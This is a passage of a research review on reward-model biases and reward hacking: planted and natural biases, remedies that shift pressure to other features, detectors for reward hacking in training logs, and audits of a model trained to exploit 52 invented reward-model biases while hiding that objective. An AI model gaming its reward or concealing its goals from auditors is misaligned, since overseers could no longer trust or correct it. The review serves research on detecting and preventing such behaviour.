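To test the remedy, Liu and colleagues sampled either 8 or 64 responses to each prompt from the language model Gemma-2-9b-it. They added the prefix to each response at random with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, then had the ordinary or repaired reward model pick the best one. Since the prefix had no connection to quality, a reward model that ignored it should pick prefixed responses at the same rate as they had added the prefix.

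The table compares that ideal with a reward model that always prefers a response with the prefix. The values for both are calculated reference points, not experimental results.

| Responses given the prefix | Selected if ignored | Selected if always preferred, N = 8 | Selected if always preferred, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | almost 100% |
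| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The repaired reward model selected responses with the prefix less often than the ordinary one did, whether choosing among 8 or 64 candidates. This is a cleaner test than the one in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, because the experimenters set the starting frequency and know what an unbiased result would look like. But it measures only selection, not training, and doesn't show whether the repaired model chose better answers.

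Liu and colleagues tested answer quality separately, using reward models without the planted prefix. The remedy raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2% but lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with DPO on the repaired model's choices gave shorter answers, and their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, up from 33.5%. These results suggest the method is useful beyond the planted case, but they don't show which natural biases it removed.

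Liu and colleagues' remedy may work less well when the biased feature accompanies better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests it in that situation alongside InfoRM, which limits the information a reward model can use, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. Under PPO, biased responses became more common with all three remedies. Their share reached 67% with Liu and colleagues' remedy and 59% with InfoRM, and neither improved answer quality much. With best-of-N selection, bias and win rate rose together. Responses from other prompts can train a reward model to score relevant answers higher, but they do little to separate quality from bias when both appear in the same on-topic answer.

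### When pressure moves to another feature

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Training pushes a policy toward whatever increases its reward, so if researchers remove the reward for one unwanted feature, the policy may shift toward another.

Researchers might check a remedy on a fixed set of preference pairs, but the responses that a policy produces after training depend on the starting policy and on what optimisation rewards. A reward model can show no preference for length on the fixed pairs and still have one on the trained policy's responses, because the two sets contain different combinations of features.

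They classify remedies by how the trained policy's responses change in true reward and in unwanted features that the remedy did not target.

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the penalty is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. For example, a length penalty might remove necessary explanations along with padding. The conditional penalty's result on film reviews could be overcorrection or harmful substitution, because the team measured a loss of accuracy but did not measure whether the policy had started using another cue.

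Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the checking data can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the researchers know the exact true reward of every response in those data. They construct four cases with the same checking data, reward model and remedy. Only the starting policy differs, yet after training each case has a different one of the four outcomes.

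A simple version uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, the remedy removes length, and the true reward is quality alone. The features are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, each with a variance of 1. Under the best policy for a given drift penalty β, removing length changes each of the other features by

change = −correlation with length / β

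The correlations here are those in the starting policy's responses. If longer responses tend to be better, for example, removing the reward for length also removes some of the pressure toward quality. With β = 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
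| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so the second feature falls. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, which is broader than the everyday meaning. The table reverses the sign of the correlation, which makes the second feature rise and doesn't affect the argument.

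The theorem shows that a check on fixed data can fail, but it doesn't show how often. It also assumes that the checking data differs from the starting policy's responses. If researchers check the remedy on the starting policy's responses and know β, they can estimate what the trained policy will do by giving high-scoring responses more weight. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

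A second theorem shows that, to identify the outcome, it is enough to measure the true reward and all the relevant unwanted features in the policies' responses, with and without the remedy. This is almost true by definition, because those measurements define the outcome categories. The hard part in practice is finding a good measure of the true reward and a complete enough list of features.

### A length penalty in practice

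To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in a response. At the highest setting, shortening a response by 34 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

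The table gives the averages. MMLU questions are multiple choice, and TriviaQA requires the model to write its own answer. Confidence is the average probability the model stated that its TriviaQA answers were right.

| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
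| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended without lowering MMLU accuracy, but at its highest level it caused problems that someone checking only those two measures would have missed. The policy answered 15 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions correctly than without the penalty, while stating slightly more confidence. Its confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of these problems.

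At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, entirely below the 53% to 58% interval without a penalty. The cause of this drop is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy dropped cautious wording to shorten its answers, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. But they didn't test whether the reward for confidence grew during training.

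The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for 4. The experiment therefore shows a harmful side effect of the length penalty, but a policy that mainly became less accurate could produce much of this pattern. The experiment involved only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't check whether the policy refused more questions. A standard test of whether the policy gave in when users challenged its answers showed no significant change.

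A second experiment shows how a check on pooled data can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published remedy that fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts it. Across five reward models, the remedy reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, measured on pooled responses to different prompts.

Best-of-N selection, however, compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.103 to 0.116 after the remedy, and for most of the reward models the correlation was now negative, so they favoured shorter responses. On maths problems, the accuracy of one reward model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The remedy had passed the check it was designed to pass, but that check included comparisons between responses to different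 prompts, which are not used in best-of-N selection.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides further evidence from natural biases. The team identified behaviours that a policy had exploited and trained a new reward model on examples of them. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. When they trained a policy against it, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate benchmark first rose and then fell, as before. Most of the exploits they found this time were different. This fits substitution well, although retraining may have introduced the flaws behind the new exploits.

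### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that its method succeeded without side effects.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| The measured true reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The measured true reward rose, but other unwanted features remained largely unmeasured | 12 |
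| No usable measurement of the remedy's effect on the policy's true reward | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row are there because of retests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of these is the method of Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey. The method improved the selected answers for four reward models and made them worse for a fifth.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* and the remedy by Liu and colleagues both belong to the group of 12. *Beyond Reward Hacking* improved accuracy in some concept-bias tests but didn't track whether the policies had become more confident or acquired other habits. Liu and colleagues measured length, but length was one of the features their remedy aimed to correct.

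The survey shows that published results rarely rule out substitution, which is hard to do because a researcher can always think of another feature to measure. It doesn't show that these remedies failed, and many of them may have worked without causing substitution.

### What one planted phrase can hide

Planting a bias makes the targeted feature easy to measure, which may draw attention away from everything else. A reward model with a planted preference for a phrase also has natural biases. If researchers remove the planted preference, the phrase count can fall to zero while the policy starts to write longer or more confident answers. The phrase count would not reflect this change, and the clean judge's score might not either if that judge also favors such answers.

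Removing a large bias can strengthen the training signal for a small one. Suppose half the responses in a large GRPO group contain a phrase that adds 0.5 points to the reward, and half, independently, have a confident tone that adds 0.05. If the responses are otherwise equal, the tone raises a response's advantage by about 0.2 standard deviations. Once a remedy removes the bonus for the phrase, the same 0.05 points raise it by 2 standard deviations, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is now much smaller. In real training, differences in quality would reduce this effect, but the remedy could still make a previously minor bias important.

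With a planted bias, unlike a natural one, researchers can also compare the repaired reward model with one that never had the bias. They can train a policy with each of these models, and a third policy with the unrepaired model. If the repair succeeds, the policy trained with the repaired model should resemble the one trained without the planted bias in accuracy, length and confidence, as well as in its use of the phrase. Differences between these two policies would point to side effects of the repair if they are larger than the differences between repeated runs.

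### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing every repaired reward model on a policy's own responses, with best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning. Researchers should report how the true reward changed, using a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward. They should also measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the remedy targets something else.

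They also recommend reporting how widely the reward model's scores vary before and after the repair. A remedy that halves every score doesn't change the ranking of any two responses, so ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't detect it. But if the phrase earns a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, halving the scores would reduce the multiplier on the phrase's odds from about 148 to 12. The phrase would become less common because the whole reward was weaker, which would also slow genuine improvements.

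The theorem shows that the same remedy can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, so they suggest testing at least two policies from different model families. They also suggest fitting the remedy on more than one kind of preference data, for example from human annotators and from AI judges, to see whether the outcome changes.

If the true reward doesn't improve, researchers should repeat the test with weaker versions of the remedy. An improvement with a weaker version suggests that the original was too strong. If no version helps, the remedy has probably removed something useful along with the bias.

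Correcting several biases at once doesn't remove the need for these checks, because the policy may still exploit a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise researchers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they tracked.

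## Can planted biases test methods that look for hidden ones?

Researchers can check a repaired reward model only for side effects they have thought of, so they also want methods that search for biases nobody has named. Such a method is hard to grade on an ordinary reward model because nobody has a full list of the biases it should find. Planting biases supplies part of that list. If experimenters plant ten biases and the method finds eight of them, they know it missed two.

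The same result can help estimate how many biases are still hidden. Suppose the search also finds 12 natural biases. If natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones, the search has found about 80% of them, so the total is about 15. If they are only half as easy to find, it has found about 40%, and the total is about 30. The usefulness of planted biases therefore depends on whether they are unusually easy to find.

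### Searching a training log

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL by adding a bonus to an AI judge's score, used it to test a detector called the Reward Hacking Detection Agent. The agent is a language model with tools for reading a training log, running calculations and tracking hypotheses. For each response, the log shows its text, the prompt, the training step, the total score and the rubric. The team withheld the clean score, the bonus, the two judges' separate verdicts and the reference onset from the agent.

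The agent has to report when exploitation began. It compares responses from early and late in training and looks for a pattern that has become common. It then counts that pattern at steps in between to narrow down when the count rises, and reads high-scoring responses from around that point. If no hypothesis holds up, it can stop without raising an alarm. In one run, it identified the closing phrase "feel free", measured how often the phrase appeared across the log, and chose step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly.

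For comparison, the team gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. They also tried two simpler monitors, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both received the policy's reasoning, and one also received the scores.

The table shows each detector's total error over the six runs in which the policy exploited the planted bias. The third column counts only how far predictions fell outside the interval of plausible onsets.

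| Detector | Total error (steps) | Error outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Monitor without scores | 217 on three runs | 172 | 3 |
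| Monitor with scores | 300 on three runs | 255 | 3 |

Guessing the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964, so even the weakest coding agent extracted information from the logs. The methods in the first and third rows use the same model, so the difference in their results suggests that the specialised search procedure helped. It also used slightly fewer tokens than Claude Code did with that model.

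The total errors depend heavily on single runs. The format bias on VerInstruct accounts for 82 of the best detection agent's 120 steps of error, although the agent's prediction lay within the 142-step interval for that run. One run accounts for 302 of the 420 steps of error for Claude Code with Haiku. Without the format run, the best detection agent still leads with an error of 38 steps, but Opus becomes the best of the general coding agents with 94, so the ranking among those agents means little.

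Both monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. An invitation to ask more questions looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it becomes common across the log. But the monitors also read far less, using about 0.1 million tokens per run against 1.7 million for the best agent, so some of their disadvantage may come from the smaller sample.

### The right date for the wrong reason

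A detector can accurately date the onset of a bias without identifying the bias. On HealthBench, one version of the agent dated the onset in the self-praise run to step 459, one step before the reference onset, but described the problem as a format template. The other version came within seven steps of the reference onset in the tone run but attributed the problem to padding with commentary about the answer. In the "feel free" run, both versions cited the phrase as evidence but labelled the exploit as longer answers or self-praise.

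Several habits can spread at the same time, so a detector may estimate when one began by tracking another. A developer who used its diagnosis to repair the judge might then remove a reward for padding and leave the planted bonus in place. Researchers could use the answer key to grade the diagnosis as well as the date, but the published totals cover only the date.

A more serious gap is that the CHERRL team didn't test the detectors for false alarms. The policy never exploited the planted bias in two of the eight settings, but the team didn't give those logs to the detectors. They also didn't report results on the comparison runs without a planted bonus. All six test logs contained something to find, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had no false alarms.

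Suppose one training run in ten involves reward hacking, and a detector catches every case but also raises an alarm in a fifth of the other runs. Out of 100 runs, it would raise 10 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Adding CHERRL's two unexploited runs to a test would barely narrow the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Even with no alarm on either, the true rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 such runs without an alarm.

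Suitable runs are also hard to find, because even a policy trained on the clean score may be exploiting the clean judge's natural biases. An alarm on that policy's log might therefore be correct.

The six runs were also fairly favourable for detection. All used a bonus of 0.5, half the range of the clean score. The detectors received scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, so if the highest total was 1.5, a perfect answer would have appeared as 0.67 without the planted feature and 1 with it. A small natural bias would stand out much less. An early trace from the agent's development also comes from one of these runs, so the test material wasn't entirely new.

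### Searching a reward model

Developers would prefer to find a reward model's biases before they train a policy on it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to search for features that raise a reward model's scores but that a stronger AI judge doesn't prefer. Their method proposes features after reading responses and their scores, then tests each proposal on pairs of rewritten responses that differ mainly in that feature. It keeps the most promising proposals and generates variations on them.

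To estimate what the search misses, they planted three biases in an ordinary reward model's scores: preferences for openings such as "Sure", for section headings and for lists. They used the same reward model as both the biased model and the judge, adding a bonus to its score in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

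The search often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers took this as a sign that the search wasn't relying only on differences between high- and low-scoring responses. A language model may suggest "starts with Sure" just because chatbots often do that. The later tests on rewritten pairs should remove wrong guesses, but the planted test covered only the proposal step.

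How often the feature appeared in the sampled responses mattered more. The search worked best when some responses had the feature and others didn't, and worked poorly when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each success rate comes from ten trials, so a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. Still, the pattern matches how a policy discovers a bias, since neither the search nor the policy can learn much from a feature that never appears.

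An unmodified reward model has no list of planted biases to check results against, so the AI judge has to serve as the check instead. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran a final test of 17 candidate biases on fresh prompts, and ten passed for both the reward model and the judge, including a preference for triple spaces between words. The test gives some idea of how many finds were genuine, but not of how many biases the search missed. The search produced candidates for only seven of the 20 topics they tried.

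In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. They check each feature this explainer proposes in two ways. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's score. They then train the explainer on its own proposals, using those that passed both checks as the preferred examples.

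For one reward model, this feedback raised the share of an explainer's proposals that passed both checks from 32% to 48%, while GPT-4o's share was 36%. The best explainers for the three reward models reached between 41% and 48%, so most of their proposals still failed at least one check.

Passing both checks shows only that the reward model responds to a feature, and some features should affect the score. Adding a correct fact, for example, should raise it. He and colleagues therefore filter out features that seem relevant to quality and treat the rest as possible biases. They insert each suspected bias into the worse response of a preference pair, then retrain the reward model to keep preferring the better one. They report that this reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and left general judging ability largely intact.

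An improvement after retraining is useful evidence, but less direct than finding a bias already known to be there. The new pairs might help partly because they are harder than the old ones, regardless of which feature they contain. Repeating the process with randomly chosen features would show how much the discovered ones contribute. The explainer's training data also included two collections of known biases, so the search started with examples. Even a successful repair can't show how many biases remain, but planting a few extra ones could give an estimate.

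### Fifty-two invented biases

The best-known blind test in this area hid the answer in a language model instead of a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, without altering a reward model to make the claims true. One claim is that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. Another is that they favour text that gives the atomic number in brackets after any chemical element.

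Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, some of whom had worked on the original, describe its three stages of training:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents that presented the 52 biases as facts.
2. It learned to act on them, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning.
3. It trained to keep its objective secret when questioned.

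For the replication, the team used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the second stage with DPO. A language model counted how many of the listed biases each response could have used and how many it did use. The team then paired the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the two lowest. The count did not measure quality, so it was closer to a score made entirely of planted bonuses than to a flawed reward model.

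To test generalisation, the team let the model read about five of the biases in the documents but tried to remove every later training example in which they could apply. If the model exploited them anyway, it had probably learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just a set of separate habits. DPO increased the model's use of both the trained biases and these five. Imitating the high-scoring responses increased its use of the trained biases but reduced its use of the other five. The behaviour the auditors had to find therefore depended on the training method as well as on the list of biases.

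In the original audit, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Only some of them found it, even after tens of hours of work (Kocher, West and colleagues, *Diff Mining*, 2026). A blind audit can therefore work, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. *AuditBench* (2026) has since extended the approach to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion.

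Two ways of sampling text from outside the model's usual assistant role had exposed the first model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active both where the model exploited a bias and where the training documents described one. In the original Llama, however, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The team already knew what to look for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

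Kocher and colleagues used the replication to test their own search method, which compares the trained model with its starting model on ordinary web text. At each position, the method lists the words or word fragments whose scores training has raised the most, then finds those that appear most often across the lists. The top results included "chocolate", "atomic", "decimal" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the invented biases. The team matched the results to at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish and multilingual text, the method also found colour words, which correspond to one of the five biases that the second stage had left out.

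These words would give an auditor a good start, but they aren't yet findings. "Kotlin" points to a topic, while the bias is a supposed penalty for one feature of the language. Some matches, such as "math" or "Tech", are loose. With 52 biases on topics from cookery to chemistry, a few words would probably match by accident. Scoring the same words against a different list of invented biases would show how many.

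The teams and the method also passed different tests. The teams found the objective, while the method found topic words for a third of the biases on the list. An auditor could recognise the objective without naming most of the biases, or list many odd behaviours without seeing what connects them.

### Do planted behaviours leave unusual traces?

A model trained on thousands of documents about one theme may show signs of that theme even when it writes about something else. If natural biases don't leave such signs, a detector that relies on these signs will perform better in tests with planted biases than in real use. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence that this kind of training does leave such signs.

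Researchers examined 33 models that had been given other kinds of narrow training, such as being taught false facts about baking. They ran each model and the version from before that training on unrelated web text, then averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words. An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without them did so for 39%, even though it could give the models ten times as many prompts.

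The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training document shares a theme, so a model can improve its predictions by keeping that theme active constantly. When the team removed this constant signal, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

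Minder and colleagues suggest diluting the planted data with unrelated documents. Adding one unrelated document for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed equally, the investigator no longer reliably identified even the subject. But in one of the three models, dilution also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to plant, so part of the drop came from there being less to detect.

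Later work makes dilution look less reliable. Kocher and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found relevant words even when there was twice as much unrelated text as planted text. Dilution had left traces that were too faint for the earlier method to detect.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. To control for the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. They then looked for the habits with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

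How the habit entered the model mattered more. In one method, which resembles planting a bias through preference pairs, the team changed a small part of the preference data in a model's normal training and reran that stage. The oracle identified these habits in about 11% of attempts on average, compared with 41% across all the training methods. This supports the objection, because the most realistic method generally produced the hardest habits to find. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the ranking of the other methods changed from one habit to the next.

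Narrow training can also make a detector look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reanalysed 19 models from that suite and found that some had lost general ability. The logit lens, a common technique that translates a model's internal activity directly into words, revealed more about the planted habit in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The models differ in other ways too, so the lost ability may not be the cause, but a poor result on a model that has lost general ability isn't good evidence against a detector.

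Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO rather than imitation, then averaging the trained model's weights with those of its starting model. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which coincided with lower chat quality in some models. This conflicts with the earlier advice to dilute as much as possible. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a detector's score on a single planted model is weak evidence of how well the detector works, and testing it on the same behaviour planted in several ways is safer.

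How strongly the objection applies to biased rewards depends on where the bias is. It applies most directly to the 52 invented biases, which the model learned from documents on a single theme. The topic words in *Diff Mining* may reflect those documents as much as the model's behaviour. The objection applies less directly to CHERRL, whose bonus involves no such documents. Its policies train on varied tasks, and the detection agent reads their answers rather than their internal activity.

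A fixed bonus for a stock phrase can produce a bias that is unusually easy to trace in the answers. The best agent's date for the slow-spreading format bias was off by 82 steps, compared with 16 or fewer in every other run. If natural biases also tend to spread gradually, the agent would be less precise in ordinary training than its total error of 120 steps suggests.

A reward model trained on a few hundred planted pairs among tens of thousands lies somewhere in between. Its training is broad, like the edited preference data that produced the least visible habits, so the bias may leave only faint internal traces. But the studies of these traces all examined models that write text, and a reward model's internal activity could differ because it is trained to output a single score.

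## Which biases do reward models acquire without anyone planting them?

Reward models often overrate confident wording, agreement with the user and certain formats. One older model also overrates padded answers, but several newer ones penalise them. Researchers have traced such natural biases to annotators' preferences, accidental patterns in the training data, and the language model the reward model was built from.

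### Five reward models tested

Fein and colleagues measured natural biases in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers trained different starting models with the same procedure. A fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. These four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so a preference for a wrong answer was clearly an error.

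The table's first two columns of figures show how often each reward model scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one. The third shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the correct answer began with a hedge. The last shows how often the model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Lost to hedging | Sided with a wrong user |
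|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It couldn't tell short correct maths solutions from incorrect ones, so its 83.7% on padded solutions came from their length. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar overcorrection, in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

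But the newer models don't penalise length everywhere. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each of several hundred ordinary prompts, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13). Also, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the maths solutions to pad them, and it may have added clumsy or faulty explanations while keeping the final answer.

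The penalty for hedging was more consistent. A hedge should make a wrong answer slightly better, but on the general-knowledge test MMLU, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 2.4% of the time. Whether the model could answer the question itself made little difference. It scored the direct version of the correct answer higher in 99.7% of cases where it could and 98.6% where it couldn't. The clearest exception was AllenAI's model, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of trivia questions.

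To test for sycophancy, the team added the user's guess to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it. DeBERTa agreed with 63% of wrong guesses and 60% of correct ones, so whether the guess was correct made little difference. The newer models agreed with at least 84% of correct guesses, but also with a quarter to over half of wrong ones.

The order of the options also affected all five models. When the options appeared in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the others mostly did better if it came first. The size of the effect varied greatly with the questions. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap between putting the correct option first and putting it last was 24 points on maths problems and zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

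Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models prefer the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This may not be a bias, because the test didn't hold quality fixed and that model's style may accompany better answers.

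### What a simple correction can remove

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over examples with a feature, such as a hedge, and over examples without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, which they subtracted from the activity h just before the model computes its score:

corrected activity = h − α × (component of h along p) × p

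With α = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. This works if the model represents the bias along roughly one direction and represents nothing useful along it.

The correction cut the average accuracy loss from hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. The corrected models tended to prefer the direct version when they knew the answer and the hedged version when they didn't. For padding, the loss fell from 25 points to 6 in AllenAI's model but hardly changed in Skywork's Llama model. Order effects shrank greatly in DeBERTa and only a little, or not at all, in the others. Correcting for all three biases at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point.

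In a related test, the team attached a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model favoured matched its ability to answer. Fully correcting the confidence bias raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. The drop probably occurred because the Llama model's preference for confidence partly reflected its ability to answer, so the bias shared its direction with useful information.

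The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. The rate at which AllenAI's model sided with wrong users on MMLU fell from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, a correct hint helped 83% of the time before the correction and 37% after. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could barely distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, so reducing one also reduced the other.

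Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to writing style as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. A similar classifier detected style moderately well, but its performance fell close to chance for four of the five models after they removed one direction. Length and hedging, which they class as removable, showed much the same pattern.

### Formats that some scorers like and others don't

Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found that scorers differ in how strongly they favor formatted text. For each format, they used 200 probe pairs of the same kind as in their planting experiments and recorded how often each scorer preferred the formatted version.

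| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |

All five scorers favored bold text, but GPT-4 Turbo favored responses with an emoji while the open reward model FsfairX penalized them. A policy could therefore learn opposite emoji habits from two scorers that are both considered good judges of quality. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, though not format bias. It preferred bold text less strongly than the original did, but it preferred lists more strongly.

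Newer reward models are less easily swayed by format, though the weaker ones still are. The benchmark RM-Bench rewrites each response in three styles, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the "easy" comparisons, the correct response is the more elaborate one. In the "normal" ones, the styles match, and in the "hard" ones, the incorrect response is more elaborate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports these accuracies:

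| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The older model scored below chance on the hard comparisons because style usually outweighed correctness. The gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from 47 points to 10 in the best of the newer models shown here, but was 35 in the smallest one.

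The three newer models in this table favour the more elaborate response, although they penalised padded maths solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the models reward added detail and formatting but penalise repetition. "Length bias" would then cover at least two preferences, which a test that measures only word count couldn't distinguish.

### Annotators' tastes and accidental patterns

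Some natural biases begin with the people or models that label the data. Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. In one dataset labelled by humans, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 did the labelling, the averages were 325 and 239. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human labellers did not. A longer answer may be better because of what it adds, so these comparisons can't separate taste from quality.

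Bharadwaj and colleagues separated the two more carefully. For each feature, they used 100 pairs of responses in which a language model had exaggerated only that feature in one response, and three people judged each pair. When the feature was flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, so they roughly matched human taste on this test. AI judges such as GPT-4o chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

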